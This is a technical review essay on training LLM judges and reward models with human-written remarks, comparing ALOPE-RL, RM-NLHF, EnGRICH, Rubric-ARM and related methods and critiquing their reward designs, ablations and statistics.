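ALOPE-RL does quality estimation, which means predicting how people would rate a translation when there is no correct translation to compare it with. The judge reads an English segment and its machine translation, then predicts the average of the three annotators' ratings. Sindhujan and colleagues trained it on 4,000 of their 5,000 segments and tested it on the other 1,000.

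The researchers trained three small models: Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. To save memory, they stored the weights at low precision and trained only a small set of added parameters. Each run took at most 100 steps on one or two GPUs.

The main measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the judge puts the translations in the same order as the annotators and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. If the judge ranks five translations as the annotators do, but swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth, the correlation is 0.8.

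### Six rewards

A remark like "Missed some parts" gives a program little to compare with a judge's critique. Sindhujan and colleagues therefore had a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, expand each remark into a list of error types and a description of about 100 words. The judge has to produce its own list and description along with its rating, and the program compares them with DeepSeek's. The reward therefore depends on DeepSeek's interpretation of the remark, and only indirectly on the annotator's words.

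They also tried Gemini 2.5 Pro for this step but chose DeepSeek because its explanations gave the judge a higher Spearman correlation (0.543 compared with 0.526). Gemini's explanations gave a higher Pearson correlation (0.560 compared with 0.420).

The total reward is a weighted sum of up to six parts, each between 0 and 1. The table shows the weights in each of the three versions tested.

| Part | What earns it | All six | Core | Ratings only |
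|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band | A rating in the same quality band as the human one | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Closeness | A rating close to the human one | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Error types | The same error types as the reference | 0.20 | 0.25 | none |
| Description | A description similar to the reference, by BERTScore | 0.20 | none | none |
| Length | A description of 60 to 140 words | 0.10 | none | none |
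| Format | Every required field filled in | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Suppose the annotators' average rating is 70 and the reference lists two error types, "untranslated" and "fluency error". The judge predicts 62, names only "untranslated", and fills in every field. The scoring guide treats 51 to 70 as one band, so the band part is 1. The prediction is 8 points off, so closeness is 0.92. The judge named one of the two types and no wrong ones, which gives 0.5. Under the core rule,

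reward = 0.30 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.851.

A judge that predicted exactly 70 but named only wrong error types would get 0.75. GRPO would therefore favor the first output, although its rating is less accurate. Within a band, each point of accuracy adds only 0.003, so in a 20-point band a perfect prediction scores at most 0.06 more than the worst one. Naming the second error type would add 0.125. When several outputs predict a rating in the right band, which one training reinforces depends mostly on the error types they name.

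The rule also has no gate. A judge can earn the reward for error types even when its rating is far off.

### Remarks in the prompt and remarks in the reward

ALOPE-RL uses each remark in two ways. The remark determines part of the reward, through DeepSeek's list of error types. It also appears next to the translation in the judge's prompt, so the judge can read what the annotators thought was wrong before predicting their rating.

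The test prompts also contained the human remarks. Including them raised Gemma's Spearman correlation from 0.226 to 0.411 before any training on the task, so that gain came from having the remarks in the prompt.

The table shows the results for Gemma. The last column uses Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, to estimate how often the judge would put two translations in the right order, compared with 50% for random guessing.

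| Training | Remarks in the prompt | Spearman | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.226 | 58.5% |
| Fine-tuning | No | 0.277 | 59.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, core rewards | No | 0.241 | 58.8% |
| None | Yes | 0.411 | 65.6% |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | 0.525 | 69.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, ratings only | Yes | 0.550 | 71.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, core rewards | Yes | 0.571 | 71.8% |
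| Reinforcement learning, all six rewards | Yes | 0.543 | 71.0% |

The best judge beats an untrained judge that sees no remarks by 0.345, but 0.330 of that lead disappears when the remarks are missing from the prompt. Without remarks, reinforcement learning barely improves on the untrained model and does worse than plain fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the ratings and DeepSeek's explanations.

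Adding the error-type reward raised the correlation from 0.550 to 0.571, or about four more correctly ordered pairs per thousand. By Pearson correlation, the judge rewarded only for ratings was slightly ahead (0.585 compared with 0.583). Sindhujan and colleagues conclude that error-type rewards play a crucial role, but these figures show a small effect at most.

Even that small effect is hard to interpret, because the judge could already see the remarks. The guidelines asked annotators to name the error type, so the prompt often contained the rewarded answer. A judge can earn this reward by sorting the remark into a category without finding errors in the translation on its own, and that skill is useless for translations without remarks.

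Gemma was also not especially good at sorting errors by type, with an overall F1 of 0.643 against the reference. It labeled about 170 test translations as error-free, but only 42 of them had no errors in the reference.

Comparing the two kinds of reward with no remarks in the prompt would test whether the reward teaches a judge to find faults. Sindhujan and colleagues report only three of the four results this comparison requires.

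| | Rewarded for ratings only | Rewarded for ratings and error types |
|---|---|---|
| Remarks in the prompt | 0.550 | 0.571 |
| No remarks in the prompt | Not reported | 0.241 |

### How much the weights matter

Each reward version also had a variant in which all the parts counted equally. For Gemma, this changed which version came first.

| Rewards | Weights as listed above | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
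| Ratings only | 0.485 | 0.550 |
| Core | 0.571 | 0.542 |
| All six | 0.505 | 0.543 |

The 0.550 and 0.571 come from different columns. The error-type reward appears to add 0.086 with the listed weights and subtract 0.008 with equal weights.

In the top row, the only change between the two columns is that the format part counts for more and the two rating parts for about a quarter less, down from 0.45 each to one third each. It is hard to see why this should make a judge much better at grading translations, but the correlation rose by 0.065, three times the gain credited to the error-type reward. Much of the variation in this table may therefore be chance. Each setting has only one score, and since the researchers split the data only into training and test segments, they probably chose the best setting by its test score, which makes that setting look better than it is.

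With 1,000 test segments, a 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.571 runs from about 0.52 to 0.61. Comparing two judges on the same segments is more precise than this interval suggests, but the interval doesn't account for random variation between training runs.

The same caution applies to the description reward. Sindhujan and colleagues always added it together with the length reward, so the separate effects are unknown. Adding both lowered Gemma's correlation from 0.571 to 0.505 with the listed weights but made no difference with equal weights. They attribute the drop to noise in BERTScore, which is plausible because BERTScore rewards similar wording even when two texts describe different faults. The length rule may also have contributed. A 60-word description gets the full reward and a 59-word description gets 0.59, so a single word can matter more than the description's content.

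The other two models did best when rewarded for ratings alone.

| Model | Ratings only | Core | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.550 | 0.571 | 0.543 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.292 | 0.283 | 0.148 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.263 | 0.225 | 0.233 |

These results use the better of the two weightings in each case. Even after training, Llama and Qwen did worse with the remarks than Gemma did with them before training. Sindhujan and colleagues suggest that Gemma can make better use of the richer rewards. Gemma may also have started with more of the skills the task requires, in which case the other two had more basic things to learn first.

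### Comparisons with larger systems

Sindhujan and colleagues report that ALOPE-RL outperforms the best existing systems. They compared it with DeepSeek-V3 and with xCOMET and CometKiwi, two specialized models that score translations.

| System | Spearman without remarks | Spearman with remarks |
|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-XL | 0.352 | Not tested |
| CometKiwi | 0.474 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.474 | 0.562 |
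| ALOPE-RL with Gemma | 0.241 | 0.571 |

The comparison with xCOMET and CometKiwi is unequal because, of the three, only ALOPE-RL was given the annotators' written remarks on each test translation. Without remarks, ALOPE-RL scored about half as high as CometKiwi. DeepSeek-V3 was the only other system given the remarks, and ALOPE-RL's lead over it was not statistically significant.

Matching DeepSeek-V3 with a 4-billion-parameter model is still an achievement, especially after training on only 4,000 segments. CometKiwi had more than 940,000 examples in 38 language pairs. But a judge that needs a human remark for every translation saves little work, because someone who has read the translation and described its faults can add a rating in a few seconds. Such a judge would be more useful where comments already exist without ratings, for example in a file of readers' complaints.

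### Word-level tags

Sindhujan and colleagues also tried giving the judge word-level tags, which mark each word of the translation as good or bad. If the translation leaves something out, the tag goes on the word after the gap, or on an end marker if the gap comes last. In the Malayalam train sentence, the tags could show where something was missing, but not that the missing detail was the carriages.

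With the core rewards, Gemma reached a correlation of 0.331 on Malayalam when given tags, 0.571 when given remarks and 0.241 when given neither. Part of the remarks' advantage may arise because the same annotators wrote the remarks and gave the ratings, so a remark reflects how bad its author thought the translation was. Even a blank remark is informative, because it may mean that the annotator saw no fault.

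The researchers tested the tags on three more Indian languages, for which they did not use remarks. The table shows Spearman correlations for Gemma, using the better of the core and all-six versions.

| Translation from English into | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning, no tags | Reinforcement learning, tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi | 0.247 | 0.269 | 0.249 |
| Hindi | 0.114 | 0.179 | 0.122 |
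| Tamil | 0.288 | 0.277 | 0.311 |
| Malayalam | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.331 |

Tags helped with Tamil and Malayalam and hurt with Marathi and Hindi. Sindhujan and colleagues note that Tamil and Malayalam are Dravidian languages, which express much of their grammar through word endings, so a tag on one word can locate a fault precisely. Marathi and Hindi are Indo-Aryan and depend more on word order. This explanation is reasonable, but the results would split along family lines one time in eight even if tags helped or hurt each language at random. By Pearson correlation, tags didn't help with Tamil.

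Reinforcement learning with tags outperformed fine-tuning in all four languages, although the fine-tuned models apparently received no tags. Without tags, reinforcement learning did better than fine-tuning in two languages and worse in two.

### Translation judges trained without remarks

Other researchers have trained translation judges by reinforcement learning without human remarks in the prompt or the reward. Tan, Mitani and colleagues trained one on about 60,000 pairs of translations, as they describe in *Remedy-R* (2025). The judge writes an analysis of each translation's accuracy, fluency and completeness, then rates both from 0 to 100. Its reward is

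reward = 1 − β × distance from the human scores, if it ranks the pair correctly, and 0 otherwise.

This is a gate that uses ratings instead of remarks. The distance grows slowly for errors of up to 5 points and faster after that, because small differences between human scores are often noise. If the human scores are 80 and 60 and the judge gives 78 and 66, the distance is 0.39. With β at 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, the reward would be about 0.8.

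Adding the distance term to the plain ranking reward raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on individual translations from 52.7% to 54.8%. Tan and colleagues then tried a penalty for poor explanations on a 14-billion-parameter judge, and accuracy moved only from 56.0% to 56.3%. The grader in that experiment was the model from which the judge's training had started, and it had no human remarks to compare the explanations with. It may simply have been too weak to help. (As the paper describes it, the penalty subtracts a score for good explanations, which would punish them. Presumably the scale actually ran the other way.)

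The judge's explanations were useful even though training did not reward them directly. When a 32-billion-parameter model revised its translations, their average quality score rose from 70.9 to 72.0 unaided and to 73.2 with the judge's critiques. Rewarding ratings and rankings can therefore produce critiques that another model can use, which weakens the case that human remarks are necessary.

However, writing an analysis did not make the judge better at ranking individual translations. *Remedy* (2025) describes an earlier model that learned from human preferences but outputs only a number. On the same benchmark, that model ranked individual translations correctly 58.9% of the time, while the three sizes of Remedy-R scored between 54.8% and 56.0%.

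Changing what the judge sees can matter more than changing the reward. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to compare up to four translations at once and rewarded it for the share of pairs it ordered correctly. Four translations make six pairs, so a ranking with one pair wrong receives a reward of 0.83 instead of zero. The training labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but most of the tests used human scores.

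| Judge, 7 billion parameters | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Scores one translation at a time | 46.7% | 48.6% |
| Compares a group | 62.3% | 64.4% |

Reinforcement learning added about two percentage points in each case, while comparing translations side by side added about 16. A judge that grades one translation at a time often gives several the same top score and misses errors that would be clear next to a better version. ALOPE-RL also grades one translation at a time, so the lack of a comparison may explain some of its weakness without remarks.

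Yang and colleagues also trained a number-only model on the same data. On the five benchmarks with human scores, it averaged 62.8%, slightly more than the group judge's 62.5%. The group judge did better overall because it scored 73.9% on a set of idioms and slang, compared with 58.8% for the number-only model. Reasons seem to help most when a translation reads well but gets the meaning wrong.

### Models that find the errors themselves

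A judge could learn to mark errors directly instead of reading or matching remarks. *Unlocking Fine-Grained Translation Quality Estimation in LRMs* (2026) describes a reasoning model trained to do this. In English-to-German translation, it found most types of errors more accurately than the model it started from, and did about as well on the rest.

The largest models can now mark translation errors without special training. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues had three of them mark errors in English-to-Russian translations and used a language model to merge their annotations. The merged result had an F1 of 52.1 against expert annotations, while another expert scored 45.5. The system cost about a twentieth as much as the experts. Adding ordinary annotations from a translation competition to the prompt lowered one model's F1 from 39.3 to 37.0, whereas adding examples that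 several experts agreed on raised it.

Smaller models are less reliable. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026) prompted open models with 9 to 30 billion parameters to mark errors and rate translations. The better ones ranked whole translation systems well, but all were poor at ranking individual translations. Half of the errors a Qwen model marked in Czech-to-German translations were repeats or referred to phrases that weren't there. ALOPE-RL's models are smaller still, and Malayalam has much less training text than German, so it isn't surprising that those models depended on human remarks.

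ALOPE-RL does not test whether a large model's list of errors in the prompt would help Gemma as much as the annotators' remarks did. If the list helped as much, the judge could work without a person at test time.

### A cleaner experiment

A fair test of remarks as a reward would keep them out of the prompt in both training and testing. It would change only the extra reward, keeping the same model, segments, ratings, number of training steps and weight on the ratings.

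| Extra reward | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| None | How far ratings go alone |
| Error types from human remarks | Whether remarks add anything |
| Error types that a large model finds without remarks | Whether a person has to supply them |
| Error types from another translation with a similar rating | Whether any extra reward would do as well |

Each version would need several training runs, with settings chosen on segments outside the test set. Different people should write the training remarks and rate the test set, so that the judge can't gain by learning one group's habits. The annotators' skill and working time should also be the same throughout, since Popov and colleagues compared annotator groups and found that both strongly affect how many errors people mark.

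Another version of the comparison should hold the budget equal, because remarks take time to write and the same money could pay for ratings of more translations. If 4,000 segments with remarks cost as much as 6,000 with ratings alone, the judge trained on remarks has to beat one trained on the 6,000 rated segments.

Sindhujan and colleagues do not report results for a judge trained on ratings alone, with no remarks. They have released their data and code, and training this judge would take at most 100 steps.

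## Making a few remarks serve many examples

Most preference data has labels but no remarks. Wang and colleagues trained the full version of RM-NLHF on 164,062 pairs of answers, and only the 36,255 from HelpSteer3 came with human remarks. The rest covered mathematics, code, safety, creative writing and other subjects. Typing a 50-word remark for each of those remaining pairs would take about 2,700 hours, not counting the time to read the answers. Developers would therefore like to use the remarks they have to learn what a good critique contains, and then grade critiques of other pairs by that standard.

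### Rewarding critiques on only some of the data

The simplest plan is to use a critique reward on pairs that have human remarks and the outcome reward on the rest. Wang and colleagues tested this by splitting HelpSteer3 in half and ignoring the remarks in one half. After 150 training steps, judges trained this way did worse than judges trained with the outcome reward on both halves.

The paper calls this result "catastrophic", which seems too strong. It plots the outcome-only scores without giving exact numbers, but the two judges trained on the mixture averaged 53.5% and 61.7% across seven benchmarks, up from 52.1% and 57.6% before training.

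Wang and colleagues blame conflicting rewards. Suppose two rollouts both reach the right verdict, one by finding a factual error and the other by praising the layout. The first gets a higher reward if the pair has remarks, but both get the same reward if it doesn't. The prompt doesn't indicate which kind of pair it contains, so training discourages superficial praise on half of the data and reinforces it on the other half.

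This explains why the mixture would help less than critique rewards everywhere. It doesn't explain why the mixture did worse than outcome rewards everywhere, since mixing two useful signals should give a result between the two. Some of the loss may be chance.

### MetaRM, a model that predicts the reward

For pairs without a remark, RM-NLHF uses MetaRM, a model that estimates the reward a critique would have received if the pair had one. MetaRM starts as a copy of the judge's base model, adapted to output a single number. Its input is the question, both answers and the judge's critique. Training minimizes the squared difference between its prediction and RM-NLHF's gated reward, which ranges from 0 for a wrong verdict to 1 + λ for a right one with a matching critique.

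1. Before its own training starts, the judge writes eight critiques for each HelpSteer3 pair. The meta-judge compares them with the remarks, and MetaRM makes three passes over the results.
2. At each step of the judge's training, the judge writes critiques for a batch that contains both kinds of pairs.
3. The meta-judge scores the critiques of pairs with remarks, and MetaRM learns from these new scores.
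4. The updated MetaRM scores the critiques of the other pairs.
5. The judge learns from both sets of rewards.

On a pair without remarks, a wrong verdict still earns 0. A right verdict earns

reward = 1 + max(0, prediction − 1).

A prediction of 1.3 therefore gives a reward of 1.3, and a prediction of 0.8 gives a reward of 1.

Under this formula, a sound critique is most likely to go unrewarded on hard pairs. MetaRM isn't given the preference label, and because it is trained on squared error, it predicts the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probability. Suppose λ is 0.5 and MetaRM estimates only a 60% chance that a convincing critique has the right verdict. Even if every such critique with the right verdict would earn the full 1.5, the prediction is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, and the judge gets no bonus.

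Step 3 updates the MetaRM because the judge's writing changes during training. When the MetaRM was trained only on early critiques, its agreement with the scores based on human remarks gradually declined, but with updates it stayed high. The table shows average accuracy on the seven benchmarks for the split-HelpSteer3 experiment.

| Reward on pairs without remarks | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
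|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| MetaRM, trained once | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| MetaRM, updated during training | 55.5% | 63.6% |
| Updated MetaRM, with no outcome reward | 55.8% | 61.4% |

Updating added less than a point to either model's score, and updating too aggressively lowered the Qwen judge's score to 54.1%. Dropping the outcome reward made little difference to the Qwen judge but cut the Llama judge's score on RewardBench 2 from 52.0% to 35.6%. MetaRM's estimates are evidently too unreliable to replace the label.

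Wang and colleagues report that the updated MetaRM did about as well as using remarks on both halves of the data. This was an easy test, because the same annotators produced both halves under the same guidelines, and they warn that the result may not hold on unfamiliar data.

For the larger collection, they also tried training MetaRM on the pairs without remarks, with one fixed target for every right verdict and another for every wrong one. This did about as well as using HelpSteer3 alone, 63.3% against 63.4%. They conclude that HelpSteer3 alone works better because they use the misprinted average of 64.8% for it.

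### EnGRICH, a model that writes a checklist

MetaRM outputs a single number, which doesn't show which fault the critique missed. In October 2026, Li and colleagues proposed EnGRICH to keep that information. It trains one model to write a checklist of the points a good critique should make about each pair of answers, and a second model to check the judge's critique against that checklist.

A larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, first converts material derived from the human remarks into reference checklists. The checklist writer learns to reproduce these from the question and the two answers, without access to the remark or the label. Each checklist has one to five points, and each point is one specific claim about one answer, such as "Response A leaves out the product's name".

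The checker then gives every point one of three labels. For example, a point might be that response B calculates 50 × 4.18 × 12 as 3,009.6 instead of 2,508.

- MATCH: the critique says that B's product is wrong and should be 2,508.
- MISSING: the critique says only that B is less detailed.
- INCORRECT: the critique says that B calculates the product correctly.

A critique that covers only part of a point also gets MISSING. The score is a version of F1:

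score = 2 × matched / (2 × matched + missing + 2 × incorrect).

With two points matched, one missing and one incorrect, the score is 4 / (4 + 1 + 2) = 0.571. The table shows how the score changes if the judge handles one point differently.

| Matched | Missing | Incorrect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.571 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.857 |

A false claim scores worse than silence, but not so much worse that the judge should avoid difficult points. If the judge has matched two points and missed two, a correct remark on a third point would raise the score by 0.190, and a false one would lower it by 0.095. The remark therefore raises the expected score if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

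Under EnGRICH's gated reward, with λ at 0.5 as in the experiments, a right verdict with a score of 0.571 earns 1.286.

### Hints for a second attempt

The checklist also helps when all eight of the judge's rollouts reach the wrong verdict, which would normally leave nothing to learn from. EnGRICH picks one of the eight critiques at random and shows it to the judge with the checklist and the label on each point. The judge then tries once more. The prompt leaves out the right verdict and includes a warning that the checklist may contain mistakes.

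If the new verdict is right, the new attempt replaces the old one. If it scores 0.571, it gets an advantage of +1.13, and each of the seven remaining failures gets −0.16. The update treats the new critique as a response to the original prompt, which has no hints, so that the judge learns to write such a critique without them.

There are only two possible verdicts, though, so a judge that wrongly chose B can succeed by switching to A. Li and colleagues withhold the right answer to discourage this, but they accept any second attempt with the right verdict, even if its critique is poor. They also don't compare the hints with a plain request to reconsider or an ordinary ninth attempt, so some of the benefit may come from the extra try.

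### Training the checklist writer further

The remarks all come from HelpSteer3, so the writer's first checklists for a safety question or a short story may be poor. EnGRICH therefore keeps training the writer alongside the judge. For each pair, the writer produces several checklists, and the checker uses each one to score the same eight critiques. A checklist receives a higher reward when its scores rank the critiques in the desired order.

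On pairs with remarks, the desired order puts right verdicts above wrong ones, then sorts critiques with equally correct verdicts by their scores on the reference checklist. On the other pairs, it only puts right verdicts above wrong ones. For each pair of critiques that should be in a certain order, the reward is

log σ( score of the better critique − score of the worse critique ),

averaged over all such pairs. If a checklist gives a critique with a right verdict 0.8 and one with a wrong verdict 0.2, its reward is −0.44. If it scores them equally, it gets −0.69, and if it reverses them, −1.04. When all eight verdicts on a pair without remarks are right, or all are wrong, the writer learns nothing from it.

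This takes up to 32 checks per pair before any second attempt, but the checker is a small local model. After training, the developer can discard the writer and the checker, because the finished judge runs without them.

### Which parts of EnGRICH matter

Li and colleagues trained on 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs with remarks and 48,000 pairs without them. The second group contained 16,000 pairs on general assistance, 8,000 on mathematics, and 6,000 each on code, safety, instruction following and writing. They used Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-4B as base models and removed one component at a time. The table gives each version's mean accuracy over seven benchmarks, calculated from the individual scores.

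| Version | Gemma3-12B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Full EnGRICH | 70.3% | 69.2% |
| No second attempts | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| No critique reward | 68.2% | 66.9% |
| Critique reward and second attempts only on pairs with remarks | 67.4% | 67.2% |
| Checklist writer frozen after learning from remarks | 66.7% | 66.2% |
| Outcome reward only | 67.4% | 65.9% |

The full method beats outcome-only training by about three points with either model. The mixture in the fourth row is close to the one that failed in RM-NLHF, but here it tied with the outcome reward on Gemma and beat it by 1.3 points on Qwen, so mixing rewards isn't always harmful. EnGRICH differs from RM-NLHF in several ways, including its graded critique score and second attempts, and the experiments don't show which difference matters.

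The fifth row is the most informative: a writer that learns only from remarks leaves the Gemma judge worse than it would be with no critique reward, and the Qwen judge barely better. Separating HelpSteer3 from the other six benchmarks shows where the problem occurs.

| Judge | Version | HelpSteer3 | Mean of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | Outcome reward only | 75.8% | 66.0% |
| Gemma3-12B | Writer frozen | 77.0% | 65.0% |
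| Gemma3-12B | Full EnGRICH | 77.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Outcome reward only | 75.2% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Writer frozen | 77.1% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Full EnGRICH | 77.1% | 67.9% |

With a frozen writer, the judges improved on the kind of data the remarks came from, by one to two points. Elsewhere they gained nothing or lost ground. Almost the entire benefit on other benchmarks depends on training the writer further, and on four fifths of the data that training uses only preference labels. (It also continues to use the reference checklists on the other fifth, and no ablation separates the two.)

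Each figure comes from a single training run. But the same pattern appears with both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

### From no remarks to 12,000

In another experiment, Li and colleagues kept all 60,000 pairs and their labels but used remarks on 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 of them. They report that more remarks consistently improved the judge's accuracy, its critiques and the checklists, and that even a small number helped. They chart the results without giving the values in the text, so it is hard to compare the gain from the first 3,000 remarks with the gain from the last 6,000.

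The writer and the checker started as untrained base models in the test with no remarks, but in the test with 3,000, Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model, had also taught them to write and apply checklists. Some of the improvement may therefore come from that teaching rather than from the annotators' remarks.

A better control would be to have Qwen3.7-Max write reference checklists for the same 3,000 pairs without seeing the remarks. If the judge did just as well with those checklists, the human remarks would be unnecessary.

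The checker's accuracy rose only slightly as the number of remarks increased, and Li and colleagues suggest that the base model might do the job without special training. If people contribute something that models can't easily replace, it is more likely to be deciding what belongs on the checklist.

### How much of the signal is still human

A remark passes through several models before it affects the judge's reward on a new pair. Qwen3.7-Max turns it into a checklist, a smaller model learns to write similar checklists for other questions, and a third model checks whether the judge's critique agrees with the checklist. No person has critiqued the answers in the new pair, and the preference label is the only information specific to it.

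Training the writer on labels can also bring back the original problem. In the French Revolution example, the label favors answer A. A checklist that says only "Response A lists several connected factors" would match critiques that choose A more often than critiques that choose B, so it would rank right verdicts above wrong ones and earn a good reward. But it ignores the inaccuracy in B that the annotator noticed. The critique reward would then encourage the judge to give the same shallow praise that the outcome reward already encourages.

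On pairs with remarks, the reference checklists work against this risk, because the writer must also distinguish good critiques from poor ones that reach the same verdict. The ablations suggest that the checklists were enough for HelpSteer3. The share of the Gemma judge's right verdicts with critiques that didn't match the human remarks fell from 23.0% with the frozen writer to 17.1% with the full method. For Qwen, it fell from 33.9% to 28.1%. Li and colleagues didn't measure this share on the other subjects, where the risk is greater because the writer had only labels to learn from.

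The remarks also reflect the standards of the people who wrote them, so a method that uses 12,000 remarks to judge 60,000 pairs applies those standards to all of them. Wang and colleagues warn that critiques from HelpSteer3 may not transfer to groups with different preferences, such as people from another region or culture.

### Checklists learned from labels alone

Several groups have trained checklist writers without any human remarks. The best documented is Rubric-ARM, from *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Its checklist describes what any good answer to a question should do, so the checklist writer gets only the question. The judge then uses the checklist to choose between two answers.

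The checklist writer and the judge both begin by imitating machine-made examples. They then train in turns, with one fixed while the other learns. The judge earns rewards for correct verdicts and for addressing every point in the proper format. The writer earns a reward whenever its checklist leads the judge to the correct verdict.

In one example, a user asks whether a thumb war is violent. Rubric-ARM's checklist strictly required the answer to address thumb wars, and its judge chose correctly. Another judge chose an answer about armed conflict because of the word "war".

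Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% across its benchmarks. The same base model scored 58.9% when only prompted to write and apply checklists, and an earlier system trained only by imitation scored 70.1%. Most of the improvement could therefore come from imitating good examples, and a smaller part from the labels. Training the writer before the judge in each round lowered the average to 72.4%, probably because an unskilled judge gives the writer unreliable rewards.

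These scores can't be compared directly with EnGRICH's. On HelpSteer3, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model in the Rubric-ARM experiments scored 61.8%, while the untrained 4-billion-parameter model in EnGRICH scored 72.1%, so the two tests differ. Rubric-ARM needs both of its models to judge responses, although its short checklists keep it fast.

Other methods vary the way the labels teach the writer:

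- *C2* (2026) checks whether a checklist moves a model's judgment toward the label or away from it. The writer learns to produce the helpful kind, and the judge learns to ignore the misleading kind.
- *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) also trains a writer and a judge in turns, but its judge scores one answer at a time.
- *CDRRM* (2026) has a large model compare the two answers in each pair and write a checklist from the differences. A smaller model learns to imitate the results.
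- *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) starts from a large model's checklists, then rewards the writer when the preferred answer scores strictly higher than the other.

The last of these papers points out that telling two answers apart is a different goal from being faithful to the task. A checklist can separate two answers by a feature that has little to do with what the user wanted and still be rewarded for matching the label.

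A related method revises a single checklist that is used for many tasks. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) used attempts with known outcomes to revise the checklist for a judge that decides whether an AI agent completed its task. The new checklist didn't significantly improve overall agreement. It reduced the share of failed attempts that the judge passed from 17.3% to 11.5%, a difference of only three attempts.

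### What people put on a checklist

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that people add something. It contains 1,147 difficult comparisons, and in many of them the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. People wrote a checklist for each question without seeing the answers. Each judge then chose between the answers with no checklist, with one it had written, or with the human one.

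| Judge | No checklist | Its own checklist | Human checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Judges were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human checklists than with their own. The judges didn't close the gap by writing more checklists. With just two items from a human checklist, Gemini 3 Flash was right 75.4% of the time, compared with 58.0% with a full checklist of its own.

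The models' checklists tended to reflect a literal reading of the question. One user asked for Java code to convert SQL database queries to the format of MongoDB, another database system, "to handle all the cases". The human checklist required the answer to state that this is unrealistic and to specify which cases it covers. The model's checklist required particular programming tools and coverage of all cases, so it favored an answer that falsely claimed to be complete over one that stated its limits.

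*RubricRAG* (2026) found a similar weakness in medicine, where checklists written by models captured the general intent of those written by people but missed clinical detail. Adding a few examples to the prompt helped only modestly. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, checklists vary widely between models, though each model's own are consistent.

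The size of the gap in Zhang and colleagues' results is partly due to their choice of comparisons, since they looked for cases in which appearances mislead. Each human checklist also took more work than a remark, because a senior reviewer combined versions that two people had written independently. The models all wrote their checklists from a prompt, with no special training. Testing EnGRICH's writer the same way, trained once with remarks and once without, would show whether short remarks can teach a model to notice that a request is impossible.

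## Learning from the words without turning them into a score

However carefully a developer scores a critique, the judge receives only one number. In the advertising example, two of the judge's three reasons matched the annotators' points, for an F1 of 0.571. Under GRPO, the unmatched comment about clear labels gets as much credit as the two reasons that matched. The F1 would also be the same if the judge had caught the hashtags instead of the missing name, so it doesn't show which points matched.

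Hong and colleagues do without the score. Their judge learns from a copy of itself that has the annotator's remark in its prompt.

### One model as student and teacher

The student is the judge in normal use. It reads the request and the two answers, then writes a critique and a verdict. The teacher is the same model with the human remark added to its prompt. It goes through the student's critique instead of writing its own, and at each position it gives a probability for every possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, and the finished judge works without human remarks.

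Suppose the student's critique begins "The most important criterion is", and the remark says that one answer gets a date wrong. The table shows made-up probabilities for three possible next words, each treated as one token.

| Next word | Student | Teacher | Student × log(student / teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| correctness | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.29 |
| originality | 0.25 | 0.05 | +0.40 |
| clarity | 0.25 | 0.05 | +0.40 |
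| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

The last column adds up to the loss at this position. If p is the student's probability for word w at position t, and q is the teacher's, the loss for an output of n tokens is

loss = (1/n) Σₜ Σ_w pₜ(w) log( pₜ(w) / qₜ(w) ).

The inner sum, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the student and teacher agree completely and grows as they differ more. Each update directly changes only the student's weights, and the teacher's weights then move 1% of the way toward them.

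This loss uses neither the preference label nor a reward, so the judge can learn from a pair even when all its verdicts agree. The method comes from work on other tasks. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) gives the teacher a worked solution instead of a remark. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback such as error messages, and shows that the method amounts to giving every possible next word its own advantage, log(q/p). In the table, "correctness" gets +0.59 and the other two words get −1.61 each.

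### Where the remark narrows or widens the choice

The remark has a large effect where the critique's criteria are chosen. Hong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 mark the words that name and define criteria in 102 critiques. These words made up 16.7% of the tokens but accounted for 44.4% of the loss. The names alone, such as "correctness", made up 0.4% of the tokens and accounted for 11.1% of the loss.

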